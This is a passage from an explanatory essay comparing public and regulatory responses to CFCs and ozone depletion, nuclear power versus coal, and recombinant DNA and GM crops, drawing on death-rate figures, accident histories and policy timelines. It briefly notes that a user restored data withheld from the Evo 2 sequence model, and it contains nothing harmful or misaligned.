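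Researchers have modelled what would have happened without the treaty. The best-known simulation, which Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published in 2009, assumed that CFC production would grow by 3% a year. In it, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and fair-skinned people in a city such as Washington burned after about five minutes of summer sun. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) credits the phase-out with avoiding hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. Since CFCs also trap heat, the original measures may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an analysis quoted by IISD, a think tank. Such figures probably exaggerate the treaty's effect, because they assume that governments and companies would have kept expanding production even as the damage became obvious, when they would surely have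 reacted, though late.

WMO reports that the official 2022 assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full volume is due at the end of 2026. News coverage in autumn 2026, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put the Antarctic hole's recovery slightly later, in the 2070s.

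The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. The agency's scientists attribute the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

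### Why the warning about ozone succeeded

The usual explanation is that scientists could test the mechanism, substitutes were available, there were few producers, and the public could picture the stakes. Comparison with leaded petrol tests each of these factors, because a factor present in both cases cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

The number of producers does not explain the difference between the two cases. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made negotiation manageable, but for years Ethyl was the only seller of tetraethyl lead in the United States, and that concentration helped the lead industry defend its product. DuPont probably changed its position in the 1980s out of self-interest. It faced possible strict rules at home that would not bind its foreign competitors, and it had the laboratories to develop substitutes and profit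 from them, so a treaty that bound everyone was better for the company.

Substitutes mattered, but their existence alone was not enough. Engineers at General Motors knew in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented knock, but it had to be added in much larger amounts, and the company could not patent it. Spray propellants were easier to replace because the substitute saved money. Refrigerants were harder, and many firms turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Like MTBE, HFCs needed their own assessment, and in 2016 governments had to extend the treaty to cover them.

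The public could also picture the harm from ozone depletion more easily than the harm from leaded petrol. Skin cancer from a thinning ozone layer was both dreaded and unfamiliar, and the first remedy was to buy a different deodorant. Lead was a familiar substance in a product that people liked, and children who lost a few IQ points from breathing exhaust still seemed well.

Of the four, the testable mechanism probably mattered most, together with the independence of the people who tested it. Scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's cooperation, and these measurements are still used to check what governments and firms report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, treaty members discussed at their November 2026 meeting why the air contains more of the gas HFC-23 than reported emissions can explain. Leaded petrol had no comparable check until Patterson built his laboratory.

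Timing also explains part of the contrast. In 1925 the United States had no environmental agency and no law that would have let one act. Once it had both, it restricted leaded petrol in 1973 and CFCs just five years later. The country had learned to regulate such hazards in the meantime, so comparing the two chemicals reveals less about them than one might expect, given that they had the same inventor.

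Governments acted on CFCs before anyone had recorded harm to people, on a theory that had survived several attempts to refute it. People sometimes cite the case as proof that governments can and should regulate without evidence, but regulators in 1978 had measurements of the gas in the stratosphere, laboratory rates for the reactions and a review by the National Academy of Sciences. They lacked a measured loss of ozone and a recorded victim, so the risk was evidence-light in the sense used here. By 1987 they had measurements of a huge loss, though its cause was still in dispute.

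The theory was also wrong about where the damage would appear first and how fast. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause and direction of the change, which was enough to choose a sensible first measure. The forecasts of the early 1980s underestimated the damage, and a government that had based its policy on the 1984 estimate would have relaxed a year before the ozone hole became known.

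## Nuclear power compared with coal

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days the German government ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. In 2020 Germany set 2038 as the last date for burning coal, 16 years after the nuclear deadline, even though pollution from coal plants was killing people every year and nobody had recorded a death from radiation at a German power reactor.

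Governments acted on thin evidence about ozone and turned out to be right. Nuclear power is the standard example of a worse outcome. People reacted strongly to it even though it had killed few people, and they tolerated coal, which had killed many.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Coal produces far more electricity than nuclear power, so a fair comparison uses deaths per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* reports deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

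| Source | Deaths per TWh | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | Air pollution and accidents, European plants |
| Gas | About 3 | Air pollution and accidents, European plants |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents since 1965, nearly all from one dam |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, including evacuation deaths |

The coal and gas figures come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. For nuclear power, Our World in Data took 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima and divided them by all the nuclear electricity generated from 1965 to 2021:

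(433 + 2,314) ÷ 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.03 deaths per TWh

At these rates, a town of 150,000 that ran on coal would have about 25 premature deaths a year. If it ran on nuclear power, it would have one every 33 years. About 1,600 people die in a town of that size every year anyway, so its residents would not notice the 25 from coal. As with lead and IQ, researchers can find these deaths only by comparing large groups.

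The Chernobyl figure is the most disputed. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* estimates up to 433 deaths, of which fewer than 100 are confirmed. It counts 30 workers and firefighters who died in the explosion or the following weeks, and 19 survivors of acute radiation sickness who had died by 2006, mostly of other causes. It also includes up to 384 expected deaths from thyroid cancer among people exposed as children, mainly through contaminated milk.

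Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll run from 4,000, by the World Health Organization (WHO), to 60,000. They are based on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose, with that small extra risk applied to a very large population. A UN scientific committee later concluded that most people's doses were too low to be expected to affect their health. Bryn Mawr College's *Conflicting Casualties*, which compiles the estimates, finds that government backing and ties to nuclear power probably influenced the figures.

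The dispute hardly affects the comparison with coal. An earlier edition of the Our World in Data article used the WHO's 4,000 deaths and calculated 0.07 deaths per TWh. With 60,000 deaths, the current method would give about 0.64, still nearly 40 times lower than coal. The current nuclear figure also leaves out routine deaths in uranium mining and milling, which the earlier edition put at 0.022 per TWh. Adding them would raise the figure to only about 0.05.

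The coal figure probably understates the global death rate, because it is based on European plants, which have good pollution controls, and because newer research finds air pollution more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. Our World in Data calculates that the rate could be four to nine times higher, or 93 to 224 deaths per TWh. That range is a rough inference from estimates of all air-pollution deaths, so it is less reliable than the ranking.

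### Three Mile Island and the accident as a signal

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, less than the dose from a chest X-ray. The accident killed nobody directly, and follow-up studies found no clear link to long-term illness.

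The Three Mile Island accident did far more damage to the nuclear industry than to public health. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about a billion dollars. Federal regulators paused new licences and ordered changes at plants across the country, which made reactors under construction slower and more expensive to finish. American utilities did not order another reactor for about three decades.

US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973 but no more than a handful in any year from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil crisis, interest rates were high, and construction costs kept rising. The accident deepened an existing decline, and nobody can say exactly how much of the decline would have happened without it.

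In *Perception of risk*, Paul Slovic used Three Mile Island to explain why a small accident can have large effects. People treat an accident as a signal about what may happen next. A train crash that kills many people changes few minds about railways, because people roughly understand how trains crash. A minor failure in a poorly understood system may suggest that experts have misjudged it and that something much worse is coming. Slovic found that this signal was strongest for hazards that people both dread and consider unknown.

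Some of this reaction was reasonable. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 1979, American commercial reactors had operated for a combined 400 years or so. If the study was right, the chance of at least one melted core by then was about 400 ÷ 20,000, or 2%, so people had grounds to suspect that the estimate was too low. But the accident was also evidence that a containment building could protect the public from a melted core, and people paid much less attention to that.

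A real disaster doesn't necessarily make people rate a technology worse in every respect. *Chernobyl’s Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys, taken just before and just after the 1986 accident. After the accident, respondents dreaded nuclear power more but rated its risk as better known and less severe. The samples are too small to settle the matter, but the results are consistent with the idea that an accident informs people as well as frightens them.

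### What the reaction to Fukushima cost

Economists have tried to measure the effects of reactor closures in Germany and Japan. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019 to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and grid limits. They then compared what happened with a simulation in which the reactors had kept running.

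Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because more people died from air pollution. The 2019 working paper estimated a higher cost, about $12 billion a year, and 1,100 extra deaths annually, so its death count may also be too high.

A rough calculation shows how much accident risk would justify such a cost. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and two accidents have released large amounts of radiation, a rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have such an accident about once in 1,000 years. If each accident cost €500 billion, closing the reactors would save an average of €0.5 billion a year. To match even the low estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, an accident would have to be six times as likely or as expensive. Jarvis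 and colleagues likewise concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

Japan's reactors had all stopped by May 2012, and fossil fuels' share of its electricity rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Imported fuel made electricity more expensive, and most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied whether people had used less heating as a result and died of cold.

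Neidell and colleagues compared regions that had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. Before the accident, nuclear power supplied 44% of the electricity in Hokkaido and Kansai but only 3% in Chugoku. Between January 2011 and December 2014, electricity prices rose by 33% in Hokkaido, 29% in Kansai and 38% in Tokyo, compared with 15% in Chugoku. They matched these changes to monthly deaths and hourly temperatures in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%. It also increased deaths associated with hours below freezing, but had no clear effect at mild temperatures, when heating should not matter.

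They estimated 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities, which held 28% of Japan's population. They then extrapolated to more than 4,500 deaths nationally, assuming that the rest of the country has the same temperatures and responds to prices in the same way.

The study probably attributes too many of these deaths to the shutdown. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its electricity prices rose by 14%, and oil passed $100 a barrel in the same period, so some of the increase elsewhere would have happened even with every reactor running. The conclusion that higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on the national extrapolation, because the estimate before extrapolation, 1,280 deaths, is below the current official count of deaths from the evacuation.

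The count of deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation stands at 2,313. More than 160,000 people left the area, some on official orders and others out of fear. Many spent months in crowded gyms and schools, and the moves took frail people out of care and disrupted medical treatment. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer, although one projection puts the eventual number at 130.

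Evacuation deaths therefore make up 84% of the deaths counted in the nuclear figure of 0.03 per TWh. On this count, measures to protect people from radiation killed far more people than radiation did. This doesn't prove that the government should have left everyone where they were, because nobody knows how many would have died without an evacuation. The tsunami had also destroyed homes and hospitals, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the evacuation. After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities responded slowly, and children drank contaminated milk, which a prompt warning could have prevented. A better plan for Fukushima might have moved fewer people and moved hospital patients more carefully.

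### What death rates leave out

An average over past accidents can badly understate the risk of a technology whose worst accident has not happened yet. In 1974, a careful analyst could have called dams extremely safe. The next year, the Banqiao dam in China failed and killed about 171,000 people. Hydropower's death rate since 1965 is 1.3 per TWh, more than 30 times what it would be without that disaster (0.04, about the same as wind).

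However, accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people over the same period (24.6 deaths per TWh × 96,876 TWh) for nuclear power to match coal's death rate, and roughly 290,000 to match that of gas. Even an accident that killed 100,000 people, which many survey respondents feared in the 1970s, would have raised nuclear power's rate to only about 1 death per TWh, still below gas. The possibility of a catastrophe is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.03, but the death toll would have to be far higher than 100,000 to reverse the comparison with coal.

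Deaths are also only part of the damage. A serious nuclear accident can make a region uninhabitable for years and require a very expensive clean-up. Coal causes lasting damage through climate change, which the death rates also leave out.

The risk of spreading nuclear weapons is harder to include in such a calculation. The technologies that enrich uranium for fuel and separate plutonium from spent fuel can also produce material for bombs. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If civilian nuclear power makes nuclear war even slightly more likely, the expected harm could exceed that of every reactor accident so far, but nobody can estimate that change with any confidence. The risk is smaller for a country like Germany, which already had the technology and had renounced nuclear weapons, than for a country building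 its first fuel plant.

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries store it at the power plants. It has caused very few recorded injuries, so the concern is mainly about whether distant generations can keep it contained. People dread coal waste less, although they breathe in coal smoke immediately.

Public distrust also had good grounds. The Soviet Union took at least three days to admit the Chernobyl accident, and only after instruments at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. It concealed the 1957 explosion at the Kyshtym weapons site for about three decades. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, admitted to falsifying safety records. People who know that operators and governments have hidden accidents can reasonably doubt official numbers, including low estimates of risk.

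Cost would have limited nuclear power even if nobody had feared it. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Fear contributed to some earlier cost increases, because regulators added requirements after Three Mile Island, but poor project management and a lack of experienced builders also raise costs. Neidell and colleagues distinguish building a reactor, which is expensive, from running an existing one, which is cheap. The case against the German and Japanese shutdowns therefore doesn't automatically support new construction.

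### How opinion has changed

Germans remained firmly against nuclear power for years after Fukushima. In a 2015 survey, 81% supported the phase-out. Deschênes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that Germans could readily picture a nuclear accident, and some had lived through the fear after Chernobyl, while nobody could easily trace a particular illness to a particular coal plant. Deschênes also mentions a strong anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s.

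By April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD opposed the closure. A 2025 survey for the price-comparison company Verivox found 55% in favour of returning to nuclear power. In the United States, support for nuclear power in Gallup polls rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025.

Energy security is probably the main reason for the change in Europe. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made dependence on imported gas look dangerous and pushed up electricity bills. Deschênes notes that South Korea paused its own phase-out because of similar concerns. Worry about climate change also helped, as did the years without another major accident. The estimated death rates of coal and nuclear power had changed too little to explain such a large shift. Opinion therefore became more favourable for much the same reason it had turned hostile, which is that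 a different danger had become easier to imagine.

Distrust has lasted longer in places close to the plants. In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the 2011 disaster. In a survey that Niigata, the local prefecture, published a few months earlier, 60% of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant.

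## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They call the result recombinant DNA. Bacteria that carry it copy the foreign gene each time they divide. Later versions of the technique produced genetically modified (GM) crops, such as soybeans that survive a weedkiller and maize that makes its own insecticide.

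People feared recombinant DNA research and genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone had recorded an injury from either. American officials imposed strict laboratory rules on recombinant DNA research in 1976 and exempted most experiments five years later. European governments stopped approving GM crops in 1998 and resumed in 2004 under rules that still apply today, although farmers elsewhere have grown these crops for three decades.

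### The letter of 1974

Scientists at a 1973 conference worried that new DNA might make a harmless microbe dangerous and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into it. The academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments with DNA from a tumour virus. His committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July.

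Much of the concern was about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that researchers used. Some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a gene that escaped from a laboratory might spread. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

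The committee said its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that some worthwhile research might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

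About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now thought that everyone should get on with the work, and he interrupted to say that nobody could even measure the risks. The majority agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

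| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal or an animal virus into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
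| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the top level, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with genes for toxins.

The main new idea was to use weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so that an accidental leak would matter much less. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that researchers had to supply. The strain also died in bile.

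The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the statement into guidelines. Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, reported in 1976 that this took the NIH's advisory committee a year and a half. In *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the NIH noted that its conditions were stricter than those Asilomar had recommended. For example, Asilomar had put human DNA at the moderate level, but the NIH required either its highest level of physical containment or its most rigorously tested bacteria.

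For many experiments, the NIH required a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling one could leave about ten survivors. The guidelines therefore combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers. They also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

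The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history for the US Congress, records that other federal agencies adopted them and that most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills to make such rules law, but none reached a final vote.

### The dispute in Cambridge

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH announced the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory at the second-highest containment level. Harvard biologists spoke on both sides. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why residents of a crowded city should bear a risk that scientists had assessed for themselves. Two weeks later the council called for a three-month halt to such work, and it later extended the halt.

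The council also appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board heard scientists on both sides, questioned them for months and in January 1977 unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions. Laboratories would have to test their strains and check whether the microbes survived in their workers' intestines. The council made the recommendations law in February.

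The lay board reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts, after more scrutiny in public than Asilomar had allowed. Scientists had feared that lay people would ban what they did not understand. This is only one case, and the board's members had months to study a question that most voters would hear about for a few minutes.

### How the rules loosened

Several kinds of evidence counted against the feared dangers. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, it disappeared from the gut within days. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease argued that a stray gene could not make K-12 cause an epidemic, because a bacterium needs many traits at once to colonise people and spread between them. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a random piece of human DNA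 would rarely produce a working protein in bacteria.

In a direct test, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and reported in 1979 that none became infected. In related tests, some injected preparations did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics argued that the NIH gave these infections too little weight. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the Falmouth consensus covered only accidents with one weak strain, but that officials used it to relax rules more widely.

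The rules slowed the search for evidence. They required a maximum-containment laboratory for the polyoma experiment, and Donald Fredrickson, NIH director at the time, wrote in his memoir that Asilomar's restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The rules also delayed useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find strict enough containment.

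Asilomar's participants had expected to relax the rules. They agreed that protection should be stricter at the start, called their risk levels interim and asked for research on whether the microbes could survive outside the lab. But the 1976 guidelines included no procedure for revising them. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, considers the missing procedure a bigger problem than the strictness of the first rules, because a proposal to change the rules could look like an attempt to break them.

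In December 1978, the NIH added a procedure for changing its recombinant DNA guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, which the NIH published at least 30 days before a meeting. The committee then debated the proposal in public, and the director decided. Fourteen new members joined the committee, six of them not biologists. The reform had taken a long time, as Fredrickson recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

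The NIH relaxed containment requirements for many experiments with E. coli K-12 in January 1980 and for other work that November. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, which about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, Johnson reports.

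The guidelines had several strengths. They assigned each experiment a containment level, which officials could lower without scrapping the system. A standing committee could change the rules within months, whereas changing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. Local committees took over routine cases as confidence grew. Still, the guidelines were not a conditional commitment, because they did not specify which results would lower which levels. The committee had to decide each time, and some of its members wanted to do the experiments. Some AI developers have since tried to specify such conditions in advance in their safety policies.

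In hindsight, the 1976 guidelines look like a response to a false alarm, as does the US swine flu vaccination campaign of the same year. Walters estimates that the guidelines and Asilomar delayed research by two or three years at most. He still thinks the caution was prudent, since nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm. The alarm looks most clearly false for ordinary experiments with K-12. Work with dangerous pathogens and toxin genes never became routine, so the good safety record is little evidence of what would have happened without limits on that work.

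### What Asilomar left out

The participants at Asilomar discussed accidents almost exclusively. They left out biological weapons because a 1972 international treaty had banned them. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was starting a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. In 1982 the NIH committee likewise decided that its own guidelines did not need to ban weapons work because the treaty already did.

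The meeting also left out ethics. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), described its subject as "the means, not the ends". According to Inf'OGM (2025), the biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in the year of the meeting that it gave no explicit thought to whether the research would lead to the engineering of wild species and eventually people. The narrow agenda helped the scientists agree within days, but it left the wider questions unsettled when companies began to sell engineered organisms.

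The public was also absent, apart from some lawyers, journalists and company researchers, and the people who wrote the rules had a stake in them. Cobb argues that they accepted restrictions largely because they feared harsher ones from the government. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks if this had become known at the time, the effort at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

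About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They included Indigenous representatives, social scientists, activists and Chinese researchers, and they discussed biological weapons at length. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that a coalition of campaign groups and academics still disputed the participants' legitimacy, arguing that scientists should not regulate themselves.

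The meeting covered so many subjects that it reached no single conclusion. It produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of the participants. One condemned biological weapons, and another proposed ways to assess organisms before their release into the environment. Others addressed "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, against which people and animals might have no defence. Participants could only set out the arguments for and against using biotechnology to revive extinct species.

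The group on AI and biotechnology discussed Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences that can generate new ones. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data as a precaution, but within a month a user had added the missing data and published the altered model, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The group proposed tiers of access to data, modelled on laboratory safety levels, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but warned that tiers alone would not be enough. Anyone with a copy of an open model can try to undo its safeguards, whereas a weakened bacterium stays weak after it leaves the laboratory.

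### Europe stops approving crops

The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe from the United States in late 1996, mixed with ordinary soybeans, so nobody could label them. In March of that year, the British government had announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. Ministers had assured the public for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 a minister had fed his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

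BSE, though unrelated to genetic modification, changed how people heard official statements about food. British officials had treated a lack of evidence of harm as grounds for reassurance. When regulators said that they had no evidence of harm from GM soya, many Europeans had recently seen a similar reassurance prove wrong. Walters contrasts this approach with recombinant DNA, where the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and so gained public confidence.

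Opposition to GM crops had causes besides BSE. Austria had recorded no BSE cases by 1997, when it banned a GM maize and more than a million Austrians signed a petition against the technology. In 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society judged the experiments badly flawed, but by then supermarkets were starting to remove GM ingredients.

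The European Union (EU) approved no GM crop after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, the body of national ministers, and needed only 26 to prevent the required majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops when ministers were deadlocked, but it did not.

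This moratorium was never written into law. After the EU adopted the new rules, the Commission ended it in May 2004 by approving imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

The EU remained deadlocked over GM crops after the moratorium ended. The European Food Safety Authority, which the EU created after the food scares, repeatedly judged GM crops safe, but ministers often failed to reach a majority for or against them. Since 2015 any member government has been able to ban cultivation without showing a risk, and 17 did so that year. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. The EU also imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and shops do not have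 to label meat from animals that ate it.

### The evidence on GM crops

In 2016 the US National Academies published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 20-member committee's review of more than 900 studies. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It examined feeding experiments on animals and the health of livestock before and after farmers switched to GM feed. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no pattern of higher rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease or food allergy that would suggest the crops were a cause.

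Comparisons between whole populations can rule out a large effect but not a small or slow one, because the populations differ in many other ways, such as diet and medical care. Sheldon Krimsky, who had sat on the Cambridge review board four decades earlier, and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 committee members had financial conflicts of interest. The Academies disputed this.

The review also supported some complaints about farming. Heavy use of the weedkiller glyphosate on crops engineered to survive it had produced resistant weeds, which the committee called a major agricultural problem. The committee also found no sign that the crops had sped up the long-term growth in American yields, despite promises that they would. It recommended that regulators test any plant with new and potentially hazardous traits, regardless of how it was made.

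### The EU law of 2026

The EU has now partly adopted that approach, but only for newer methods. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM law of 2001. The court kept the exemption for plants bred by irradiating seeds because that older method had a long safety record, even though it causes many random mutations.

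The Commission proposed a change in 2023, and the EU adopted it on 17 June 2026. The European Commission states that the regulation took effect on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, with the old rules in force until then. It covers edits to a plant's own DNA and genes from plants that could cross with it. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes two categories:

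- NGT-1 plants ("new genomic techniques") have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like ordinary plants.
- NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels. Governments can ban their cultivation.

Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot count as NGT-1, however small the change. Organic farmers may not use either category of NGT plant. Breeders must label NGT-1 seed, and a public database will list the varieties, but the food will carry no label. In AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), an official of the consumer group Safe Food Advocacy Europe objected to "invisible and undetectable NGT plants". Farmers will see the label on the seed bags, so the objection applies mainly to shoppers.

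Ownership was also disputed. According to *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (2026), by the law firm Reddie & Grose, earlier proposals would have excluded these plants from patents. The final law instead makes applicants disclose their patents on NGT-1 plants and sets up an expert group to study the effects on farmers and breeders. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, notes that the law creates no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

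### Why evidence changed one set of rules faster

Critics of recombinant DNA research had asked whether altered bacteria would survive, spread and cause disease. Experiments could test this, and each negative result removed a reason for containing the bacteria in laboratories. Many opponents of GM crops raised questions that could not be settled by safety tests such as rat studies. In focus groups held in five European countries around 2000, people asked who had decided to introduce the crops, who would profit, why shoppers had no choice and who would answer for unforeseen effects. Some ecological concerns can be tested, but the results vary with the crop and the place, and the evidence on resistant weeds contradicted the industry's position.

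The two technologies also benefited different people. Biologists wanted looser rules because delays held up their research, and they had seats on the committee that could loosen them. The first GM crops made work easier for farmers and earned money for seed companies, but European shoppers got food that was no cheaper or better, so they lost nothing noticeable by refusing it. Europeans readily accepted insulin from engineered bacteria in the 1980s. Patients could see how it helped them, and the bacteria stayed in closed tanks.

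Decision procedures widened the gap, because one NIH vote in 1981 could free most experiments from restrictions at once, while each GM crop needed its own approval from governments that had to answer to hostile voters. Even the 2026 reform left the main rules for older GM crops in place. Politicians changed the law for a newer technique that they could present as close to ordinary breeding, but they kept weedkiller tolerance, the trait most associated with the original dispute, under the strict rules.

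## How often early warnings about technology proved true

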